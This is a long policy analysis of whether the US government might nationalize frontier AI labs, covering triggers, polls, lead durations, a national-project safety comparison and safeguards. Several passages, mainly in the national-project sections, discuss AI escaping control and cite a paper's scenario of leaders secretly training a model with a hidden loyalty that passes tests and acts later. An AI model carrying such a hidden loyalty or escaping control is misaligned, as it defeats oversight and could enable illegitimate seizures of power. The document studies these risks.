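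No frontier lab has needed such a rescue. OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, according to Lichtenberg, while Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The sales would raise money and spread any losses among many more investors. The closest precedent is the stake the government took in Intel when the company was struggling.

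An essay on Schneier on Security treats a collapse as an opportunity, preferably to turn both labs' products over to public agencies. It also suggests that OpenAI could go back to being a nonprofit, or that both labs could become university research centres. But a private company could buy a bankrupt lab first. Google, Amazon or Microsoft would have good reasons to bid for its staff and models, and the government might prefer a sale to a larger American company over running the lab itself. State ownership becomes more likely if the whole industry fails at once, leaving no company able to buy.

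### Why did officials stop short of ownership?

The simplest explanation is that officials got most of what they wanted through milder measures: more testing of Anthropic's models, a later launch for OpenAI's, and other suppliers for the Pentagon. Buying a lab would have taken far longer and worked no better for any of these aims.

Cost also discourages a takeover. Even OpenAI's idea of giving the government 5 percent of its shares involves about $42.6 billion of stock at the company's March valuation, and NBC Palm Springs reports that the transfer would probably need an act of Congress. A full takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and intellectual property that, according to the Cairo Review, are unlikely to be settled quickly.

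Courts restrain seizures more than lesser measures. The steel case gives a lab's owners a strong precedent against a seizure, whereas officials can lift a release restriction before a judge rules on it. Officials therefore have a reason to choose brief, narrow orders even when they want more control.

The companies' influence is harder to measure because it can work for or against government control. Officials had briefed large technology companies on the May order the same week Trump shelved it, but the timing doesn't prove that the companies stopped it. Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Amazon's report about Fable contributed to the controls on Anthropic, and Altman has promoted a public stake.

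Some in Trump's own coalition also oppose government ownership. Lichtenberg quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, takes the threat of nationalization more seriously than most of his peers. He said in June that he had been telling technology leaders for six months that the government would nationalize them, and he blamed executives who boast about replacing workers with AI.

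The risk of losing foreign customers is another reason against a takeover. The Cairo Review argues that each new American intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to buyers who fear that Washington could cut them off. An outright takeover would give those buyers a much stronger reason to switch.

Some of these brakes would fail in a crisis. Congress can find money quickly, as it did in the pandemic. Judges may defer to the president, and a lab blamed for a disaster would have little political support in Washington. The most important brake is probably that milder tools are enough, but they would not be if the danger came from inside the lab or if every leading lab refused to cooperate.

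### Which official texts mention nationalization?

The clearest official text on what would trigger a takeover is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Republican Senator Hawley and Democratic Senator Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. It would create an Energy Department programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise".

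The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most people do. An AI could qualify if it matched people at most tasks, worked alone for long periods and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Officials would therefore have to plan for nationalization based on a forecast, possibly well before any system was far more capable than humans.

More immediately, the bill would also require developers to hand over their code, training data and model weights whenever the department requested them for the programme. A company that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This would give the government a much firmer claim to a lab's weights than the Defense Production Act does, but only for testing and related work.

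Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, reused much of this material in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released on March 18, 2026. The Cairo Review quotes the same phrase about nationalization from her draft and reads it as an early sign of contingency planning. The New American's *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* quotes passages on compulsory testing that match the earlier bill almost word for word. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the draft would direct the Energy Department to study nationalizing labs. Blackburn's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), promotes the testing programme but does not use the word "nationalization", so she does not appear to have been campaigning for a takeover.

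By contrast, the White House's legislative framework, released two days later, asks Congress to stop the government from "coercing technology providers, including AI providers" to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. That would not rule out coercion on national security grounds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would address the same danger by forbidding anyone, including the government, to build superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place.

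### Polls and forecasts

Americans' support for state control depends on the kind of control. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,976 adults conducted on February 25, 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. In the report's summary wording, 45 percent opposed "using emergency laws to force AI company compliance" and 35 percent supported it. Forty-seven percent saw penalizing Anthropic as government overreach, while 29 percent saw it as a national security necessity.

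Sharing the profits is more popular. TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* reports a survey in which 69 percent wanted to put half of the big AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support fell only to 64 percent when the question linked the plan to Senator Sanders. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* connects the result to anger over layoffs and reports critics' reply that taking half of a company would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Many people who would welcome a dividend might still object to officials running a lab, so the 69 percent is poor evidence of support for a full takeover.

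Forecasters have mostly considered steps smaller than a takeover. On June 10, 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 20 percent chance that the federal government would hold any stake in Anthropic, even a single share, by January 2027. The chance of a controlling stake must have been lower. The forecast noted that Anthropic was not part of the talks then under way with other companies. No federal stake of any size had appeared by early December.

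Investors also seemed unworried by the Pentagon's attack on Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a market on the company's expected value at its initial public offering. The figure fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the supply chain designation, then recovered within a day or two. Traders may have expected the courts to side with Anthropic, which turned out to be only half right. Still, the quick recovery counts against jhallard's prediction that a public fight with the government would be enough to scare off a lab's investors.

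### Which control would each trigger produce?

The table uses the Cairo Review's four levels of control: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and state ownership. The last two columns are judgements based on events so far, and they assume that each trigger occurs on its own. Two triggers together, such as a disaster during a war, could produce a stronger response than either alone.

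| Trigger | Closest event so far | Most likely level of control (judgement) | What could lead to ownership (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Conditional permission | The model is dangerous even inside the lab |
| Late discovery | Amazon's report of the Fable flaw, 2026 | Visibility, through mandatory reporting | The lab hid the model deliberately |
| Military dependence | Claude's use in the Iran war, 2026 | Operational integration | The only capable supplier is about to fail or be sold |
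| Rival state's advance | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Operational integration | War is close and private labs are losing |
| Theft of weights | Thefts of trade secrets | Operational integration, through imposed security | The lab repeatedly fails to protect its models |
| Refusal of an order | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Conditional permission, through terms set for all suppliers | No other lab can do the work |
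| AI disaster | Hugging Face hack | Conditional permission, with shutdown powers | The lab cannot or will not stop the system |
| Financial collapse | Intel stake, 2025 | State ownership, probably partial | No private company can afford to buy the lab |

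## Would the lead survive a takeover?

A government that took over one American lab would probably lose that lab's lead over its domestic rivals, because such leads now last only weeks. America's lead over China, roughly three to seven months, could survive a short interruption if most of the researchers stayed and worked as hard as before.

### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A lab can lead for longer than any one of its models because it sometimes overtakes itself, as OpenAI did when o1-mini and then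 o1 set records in late 2024.

In October 2026 the best models from three labs were within three points of each other, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Epoch AI calculated that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, three points equal about two and a half months of progress.

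Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 and raised the record to 174. OpenAI had also reached 174 by November 26, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, so Anthropic's five-point lead, equal to about four months of progress, lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI is unlikely to have done four months' work in that time, so it probably had a strong model nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out.

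China has been further behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 its models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. More recent Epoch AI figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. In 2026 the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

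*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with a different index, by finding the first public closed model that had matched each open model's score. On December 3 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on November 4, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

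Open models are further behind closed ones in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. AISI found that the best open model did better on narrow tasks than in long simulated attacks, where it only matched a closed model from seven months earlier.

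These gaps limit how long seized weights would stay valuable. If a government copied a lab's best public model but could not improve it, anyone with enough chips might be able to download an equally good general model about three months later, and an equally good hacking model about six months later.

### What the labs have not released

All these measurements cover public models, so the real leads could be longer or shorter. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux said the model had made his team so much more productive that some plans moved forward by six months.

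That is one manager's account of his own company's product, and he was planning new features, not new models. But it suggests that a lab gains a lot from using its best model before anyone else can. OpenAI's quick response to Fable 5.2 suggests that competitors have private models too. Officials who took over one lab would learn what it had been holding back, but they would still have to guess what the others had, especially in China.

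### How a lab might slow down

In jhallard's scenario, the lab slows down before its employees start to leave. After the government orders it to retrain its model, employees work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and write documents to protect themselves from blame. They deliver the new model, but it takes twice as long as usual.

Three or four key people then leave within a month. The first to leave are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. They object most strongly to the order and are rich enough to give up their remaining shares. The lab has to reorganize its research teams, and the new managers don't fully understand the systems they inherit. Work unrelated to the government also slows. By the end, the government controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

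Officials might not notice the lab losing its lead until it was too late. They can see benchmark scores, completed checklists and a company's willingness to sign contracts, but they would struggle to see how quickly the company turns research ideas into its next model. jhallard expects labs to start working toward what officials can measure, much as defense contractors place factories where the jobs will please Congress. Strong commercial demand would limit this, because private customers would still choose the better model.

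The scenario assumes that researchers would leave or slow down if the state took control, and that a lab cannot stay ahead without them.

### Do researchers leave, and does it matter?

A government that replaced a lab's chief executive could face a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. But those employees had a job offer from Microsoft and valuable shares to protect, and they were demanding their chief executive's return, not objecting to government work.

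Protests against military work have had less effect on staffing. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, although only about a dozen people had reportedly resigned over it. The company also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025 and no mass resignation followed. Most people who object to a policy apparently stay, though jhallard would say that the few who leave may be the ones a lab most needs.

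A lab can also keep its lead after losing senior people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the start of 2021 after disagreements about safety. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two years later and led the field for longer than anyone has since. The departures eventually hurt OpenAI because the people who left built its strongest competitor. A state that drove out a lab's best researchers might do more damage by creating a rival than by weakening the lab.

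Meta's attempt to buy its way back to the frontier also looks less clearly like a failure than it did when jhallard wrote about it. In April 2026, less than a year after its hiring campaign, Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scores at about the level of a model OpenAI had released four months earlier. So a rich buyer can assemble a team that comes fairly close to the frontier. But a four-month lag is too long for a government that wants to keep a lead of three to seven months.

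Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers a partial test of whether government pressure slows a lab down. Anthropic's best score rose from about 156 in February 2026, when the dispute became public, to 174 in November. That is a gain of about 18 points in nine months, compared with about 11 on the normal trend. Its staff evidently kept working well under pressure. However, Anthropic had refused the government's demands and won some protection in court, so its employees never had to build something they opposed. Defying the government may also have strengthened their loyalty.

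Where researchers could go matters as much as whether they would leave. If the government took over one lab, its staff could join another American lab, and the country would keep their knowledge. If it took over all of them, researchers who objected would have to move abroad, start something new or leave the field. Fewer would probably leave, but the country would lose more with each departure. Taking over every lab would also end the competition between them. jhallard warns that a single state-backed champion would slow down without rivals, and that the American lead would then shrink.

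### What a state can offer

A government can also make researchers want to stay, and compute may be the best way to do it. A project that pooled several labs' chips could let researchers run experiments too large for any single lab. Many researchers care more about interesting problems than about another million dollars, as jhallard says, and these experiments would give them a reason to join.

Money would help with younger staff, who have had less time to get rich. The state could also guarantee the project's budget for years, so the project wouldn't depend on investors' moods as private labs do. It could shield employees and their companies from lawsuits too. jhallard considers money a government's fastest tool but thinks it is rarely the most effective, because the labs mainly lack talent, speed and hardware. The audits and reporting rules that usually come with public money could also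 slow the work.

The state can also protect researchers and their work from foreign spies better than a company can. That matters most to people who already fear that China will steal their work, and they might see government security rules as a reason to join rather than an annoyance.

A sense of duty could be stronger than any of these, as it was for the many Manhattan Project physicists who feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience when it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme. But many senior scientists at Los Alamos returned to universities within months of the war's end. An appeal to duty might therefore keep an AI project together during a crisis, but not through a long rivalry with no clear end. It would also mean less to foreign researchers.

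### A simple model of the lead

A little arithmetic shows how much the delay and the staff's later pace matter. Suppose that a lab leads its rival by L months when the government takes over. The lab stops improving its models for d months and then advances at r times the rival's pace. Before month d, the lead shrinks by a month every month. At any later time t, counted in months from the takeover, it is:

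lead = L − d + (r − 1)(t − d)

The first two terms give what remains of the lead after the stop, and the last term gives what the lab gains or loses afterwards. With a six-month lead, a four-month stop and a later pace of 1.5, the lead falls to two months. It then grows by half a month every month and returns to six months at month 12. With a three-month lead, the lab is a month behind by the end of the stop and draws level at month 6.

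When r is below 1, the lab keeps losing ground after it restarts. At 0.8 times the rival's pace, it loses another fifth of a month every month, and even the six-month lead is gone by month 14. A lab can also lose its lead without stopping. In jhallard's scenario, the retraining takes twice as long as normal. If all the lab's work slowed that much, r would be 0.5, and a six-month lead would disappear in a year.

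| Lead at takeover | Length of stop | Later pace (r) | Lead at month 4 | Lead at month 12 | Lead at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 1.5 | −1 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 0.8 | −1 | −2.6 | −5 |
| 6 months | None | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | −6 |

A negative number means that the rival is ahead. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. A lab that had been advancing as fast as its rival might reach a pace of roughly 1.5 with 2.5 times the compute, if it kept all its staff. If departures and lower morale then cut its output by a fifth, r would fall to 1.2, and the lab would need 24 months instead of 12 to regain its original lead. A cut of a third would cancel the gain from the extra compute, and the lead would stay at two months.

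The time needed to regain the original lead is d × r / (r − 1), which does not depend on how long that lead was. A longer lead only protects the lab from falling behind in the meantime, and the lead at the end of 2026 might not do so for long. If the true American lead is closer to Raschka's three months than to the older average of seven, a four-month stop would put China ahead for a while. An eight-month wait for clearances would use up even a six-month lead.

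The model also assumes that the rival keeps a steady pace. But the rival could speed up if it hired the researchers who left, or if its own government was alarmed by the takeover and gave it more money and chips. It could also slow down if it had been learning from the lab's public models and the new owners stopped releasing them.

### What changes when AI does the research

AI already does some of the work that a lab relies on its staff to do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that by mid-August the company's research teams were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

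The agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that they completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI says people are still central to the work, setting its research priorities, judging which results are worth pursuing and deciding whether to scale up a system.

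Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. This judgement is a large part of a lab's tacit knowledge, which means AI has so far replaced the work that a new owner could most easily have hired people to do. The lab may need fewer researchers, but losing any one of them could do more damage.

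Automation could also make the staff's tacit knowledge easier for a government to take. AI agents keep detailed records of their instructions, code and failed attempts, which people often share in conversation instead. A government that obtained those records along with the models and compute would get more of what the staff knew than it could have a few years earlier. Agents could also keep experiments running under a few approved researchers while the rest waited for clearances, which would shorten the pause in research.

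jhallard expects support, operations and finance jobs to go first, then software engineering, and does not know whether AI can replace the core researchers. Perhaps 50 people will remain whose judgement nobody can copy, and they would have great power to resist a takeover. If AI can replace them too, the government could simply wait until a lab no longer depended on people who might leave. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the likeliest outcome in the long run, although politicians have strong reasons to act sooner.

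The simple model understates the harm from waiting because it treats r as fixed. Once AI does most of the research, a lab's pace depends on how good its latest model is. A lab that stopped for four months would restart with the same AI researchers, while its rival would have spent those months building better ones. The lab could then have a lower r when it needed a higher one to catch up.

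## Would a national project be safer than competing labs?

A single national project would probably be no safer than several well-regulated labs, and it would be more dangerous if its leaders or the president abused it. It would end the race between American companies, but China might respond by speeding up or by attacking the project. The most direct comparison of the two arrangements is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Forethought guesses that centralization is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain about this.

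### Less racing at home

A lab that spends an extra month testing a model can lose its lead to a rival, so competition gives it a reason to cut the tests short. A merged project would have no American rival, although teams inside it might still compete for chips and promotion.

A related argument for a single project is that each lab's attempt to build superintelligence is a separate gamble. Suppose that each of five labs has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, so one project with the same 5 percent chance would be far safer. But the labs' risks aren't independent, because the labs use similar training methods. All five could fail together or not at all, which would bring the combined risk much closer to 5 percent. One project with all five labs' chips might also attempt something riskier than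 any single lab would.

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that rivals have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Researchers at Amazon, which builds its own models, found the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5. Regulation could also stop labs from skipping tests, so a merged project should be compared with regulated competition. But good rules are hard to write for a technology this new, and Forethought lists a failure to regulate the labs as one way its conclusion could be wrong.

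### More racing abroad

A merger could in theory speed up American AI development by pooling the labs' chips. If that gave the United States a longer lead over China, it would have time to pause later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be most valuable.

Several things could cancel that benefit. China might merge its own labs in response, and might do it more efficiently. Bureaucracy and having fewer independent teams could slow the American project. China could also try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips.

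Even with a longer lead, the project might not pause. A president who had persuaded Congress to fund it to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should stop while ahead. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since it continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

### Would China let the project finish?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage a US Manhattan Project for AI. They reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps by locating the submarines and mobile launchers that make nuclear retaliation possible. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so China would act before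 the project was complete.

They describe a series of increasingly aggressive responses. A rival would begin by spying, then use hackers or insiders to secretly degrade training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power, and finally use missiles. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

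They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and that governments should maintain it instead of pursuing a national project. Each side would make clear what would provoke it, place large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that could distinguish an ordinary consumer service from an attempt to build superintelligence.

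Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting their opponents' assumptions. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. But then China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

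- China does not realize what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely given the chips, electricity and staff involved.
- China believes it can still win, in which case the race is too close to leave time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal a national project's work, China can keep up with little effort, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

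These are arguments against any race for superintelligence, not only against a national project. China could attack OpenAI's or Google's data centres for the same reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". A national project would increase the danger by giving the work an official military purpose and possibly gathering the best staff and chips in one place, but some danger would remain if the labs stayed separate.

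The arguments also depend on a sudden leap in capability. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress were gradual, other countries could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A government project that only protected model weights or tested dangerous models would give China much less reason to attack.

Relying on sabotage to keep the peace is also risky. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such attacks could escalate into war. If projects became well protected against hackers and insiders, only missiles could stop them, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. It might also be hard to know when to act, because a data centre running an AI system that researches how to improve itself could look from outside like any other busy data centre.

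### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the other would too. In their numerical example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2, because it still faces the risk of war and of losing control, and the other gets nothing.

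Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when 10p > p + 1, or when p is above one in nine. On these numbers, inspections could work even if they were quite unreliable.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. If that were worth 8 points instead of 2, a country would need to be more than one-third sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth more than 10, each country would always do better by racing, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a lone winner would do badly, but a president whose advisers say American engineers can control the technology might disagree.

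Another of their examples shows how a reasonable government could still choose to race. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance that an American superintelligence would escape control and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they would go ahead. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5 percent, they would do better to wait.

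Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because training a superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same result with far less compute. A single government site might be easier to inspect than a dozen company ones, but only if the government let foreign inspectors into its most secret project.

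### One target or several

A single project would give spies fewer security systems to attack, and it could use the government's best defenses. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps earlier, before its protections were ready. Some risks grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could offer spies more ways in than several small labs. The Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union even though it had a single military command.

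Forethought suggests that centralizing AI development would help more against weak attackers than strong ones. Better security would keep out terrorists and small states that lack the skill to break in. China has the skill and a strong motive, which centralization would increase.

The government could protect the labs without merging them, either by giving several labs the same help or by setting high standards and making the companies pay to meet them. Forethought admits that it lacks security expertise. The case for a single project would be much stronger if the government could properly protect only one site, but nobody has shown publicly that this is so.

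### Public control or one executive's control

Supporters of a national project argue, much as the Pentagon did against Anthropic, that decisions about such a powerful technology should be made by people voters can remove. Congress could also refuse to fund a project it disliked.

But the executive branch would run the project day to day, and advanced AI could weaken the other branches' hold over it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of that danger. It starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse orders or warn the public. AI that could do these people's jobs would remove that protection in three ways.

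A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A project's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass its tests, be installed in military equipment and act on that loyalty later. Or a few officials could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion until the officials were too powerful to resist.

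A single project would make the last two easier. Forethought notes that no American competitor would have similar models to resist with, and that fewer independent experts would be able to find a hidden loyalty. Commercial competition now pushes labs to sell their best models widely, and a monopoly would have much less reason to do so. Davidson and Hadshar also wrote Forethought's comparison of one project with several, so these two works are not independent judgements.

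Private labs don't remove the risk of a coup. A company's leader could also plant a secret loyalty in its AI systems, and if one lab pulled far ahead, it would have the same monopoly as a national project with less public oversight. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems more capable than today's, and no one has attempted such a coup. Their argument is still a good reason to keep power divided, because a successful coup would be hard to reverse. It should also worry people who mainly fear that AI will escape control. A leader who had removed human officials would have to rely on AI systems, with few people left to check them.

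Katzke and Futerman think the problem may have no solution. If superintelligence can defeat foreign armies, whoever commands it can also defeat domestic opponents, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* extends this worry to other countries, suggesting that if AI begins to improve itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

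A government that owned the leading AI project would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating itself. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it neglected safety. A national AI project would have the same problem unless a separate agency could stop its work.

### Time for safety work, and critics to check it

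A project with guaranteed funding and no domestic competitors could spend more time on each model. It could also move its best researchers from building more capable AI to controlling it, which a company would hesitate to do if its investors wanted growth.

Whether a national project would be safer depends on how much risk its leaders would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who thought defeat by China would be as bad as losing control of AI would accept a more than 10 percent chance of losing control. A company can be just as reckless, but it risks losing customers and being taken to court.

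A secret project would also lose some of the people who catch mistakes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Researchers who resigned from a classified project would have to leave most of the evidence out of such warnings.

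The government could publish safety results without publishing training methods, and give some outside experts security clearances. But officials would choose those experts and could withdraw their access. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a project built in a race could have proper political oversight, because it would be rushed and secret.

### The politics of 2026

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, has made the most forceful case for nationalization from the left. His main reason is that only the state is powerful enough to stand up to the billionaires who control AI (Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*). In November, he called this "a sovereignty question" and said the owners should get nothing (Ackerman, 2026, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*). He was correcting readers who thought he wanted a bailout, one of whom had reminded him of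 the large sums France paid to nationalize companies in the 1980s.

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to nationalize AI companies, but Congress let that law's power to requisition property lapse, and the Constitution requires payment for property the government takes. Nationalization would also give the national security state direct ownership of the companies' models, though Ackerman objects to the companies embedding themselves in that state. He hopes a revived American left would be in charge, but control of the models would pass to whoever won the next election.

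Adam Thierer rejects both full government ownership of AI firms and milder forms such as equity stakes. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that companies in a market find out which ideas work by trying them and sometimes failing, whereas officials who part-owned AI firms would have to decide which firms deserved help and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. NetChoice, a technology industry group, likewise calls government stakes "a Trojan horse for partial nationalization".

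This is a good argument against letting the government choose commercial winners. It is less convincing about catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab that caused it, so competition alone would not make labs careful enough. Thierer's general rules could address this problem, but they would have to be strict, and he warns against top-down pressure on AI development.

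David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and current adviser on AI, blames the labs for the demand to nationalize them. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his complaint that AI executives had advertised the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. Sacks wrote that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had begun to take back their predictions of mass job losses, but that the damage to public trust was done. He said of Senator Sanders's plan for the public to own half of the big labs, "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax".

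Sacks is probably right that the warnings made public ownership more popular. A company that compares its product to the atomic bomb should expect people to ask why the product is in private hands. But the warnings' effect on public opinion doesn't show whether they are true. The labs should correct them if they are exaggerated, but the public needed to hear them if they are accurate. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that Sacks considered the fears "a panic" and left safety to the developers. Hendrycks and colleagues had already dismissed a policy of no restrictions on developers as neither credible nor coherent, because it would let terrorists and hostile states obtain dangerous models.

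Sacks also fears that officials would use a government AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He expects conservatives to be the victims, but a progressive could have the same fear about a Republican president. Sanders, by contrast, wants the government's shares to let it block company decisions that could harm Americans, according to Ma.

The dispute divides both parties. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Trump's supporters for calling Democrats socialists and then welcoming federal stakes in private companies. But most of the politicians involved are arguing about money and influence, and government ownership of half of every lab would not necessarily make any model safer.

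### Safeguards for a national project

If a government created a single project, the simplest safeguard would be to limit its role. Forethought suggests that the project could train and test the basic models, then be required to share slightly less advanced versions with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies.

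Davidson and his co-authors want rules against using AI to seize power, built into the models and enforced on staff. Independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and the military would buy its most important AI systems from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control everything. Buying from several suppliers would be almost impossible if the country had only one project.

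Congress could require regular reports and confirm the project's leaders, as Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests. It tried something similar in 1946, when it set up a joint committee that the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep fully informed. Members learned far more about the nuclear program than Congress had during the war. But critics came to regard the committee as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

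| Safeguard | What it would protect against | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate builder, seller and regulator | One group controlling every use | The president directs all of the agencies involved |
| Congressional oversight | Secret or illegal projects | Members depend on the project for information |
| Outside audits | Hidden loyalties and poor safety tests | Auditors miss a trigger or lose access |
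| Limits on use | Political manipulation and domestic surveillance | Officials grant themselves exceptions |
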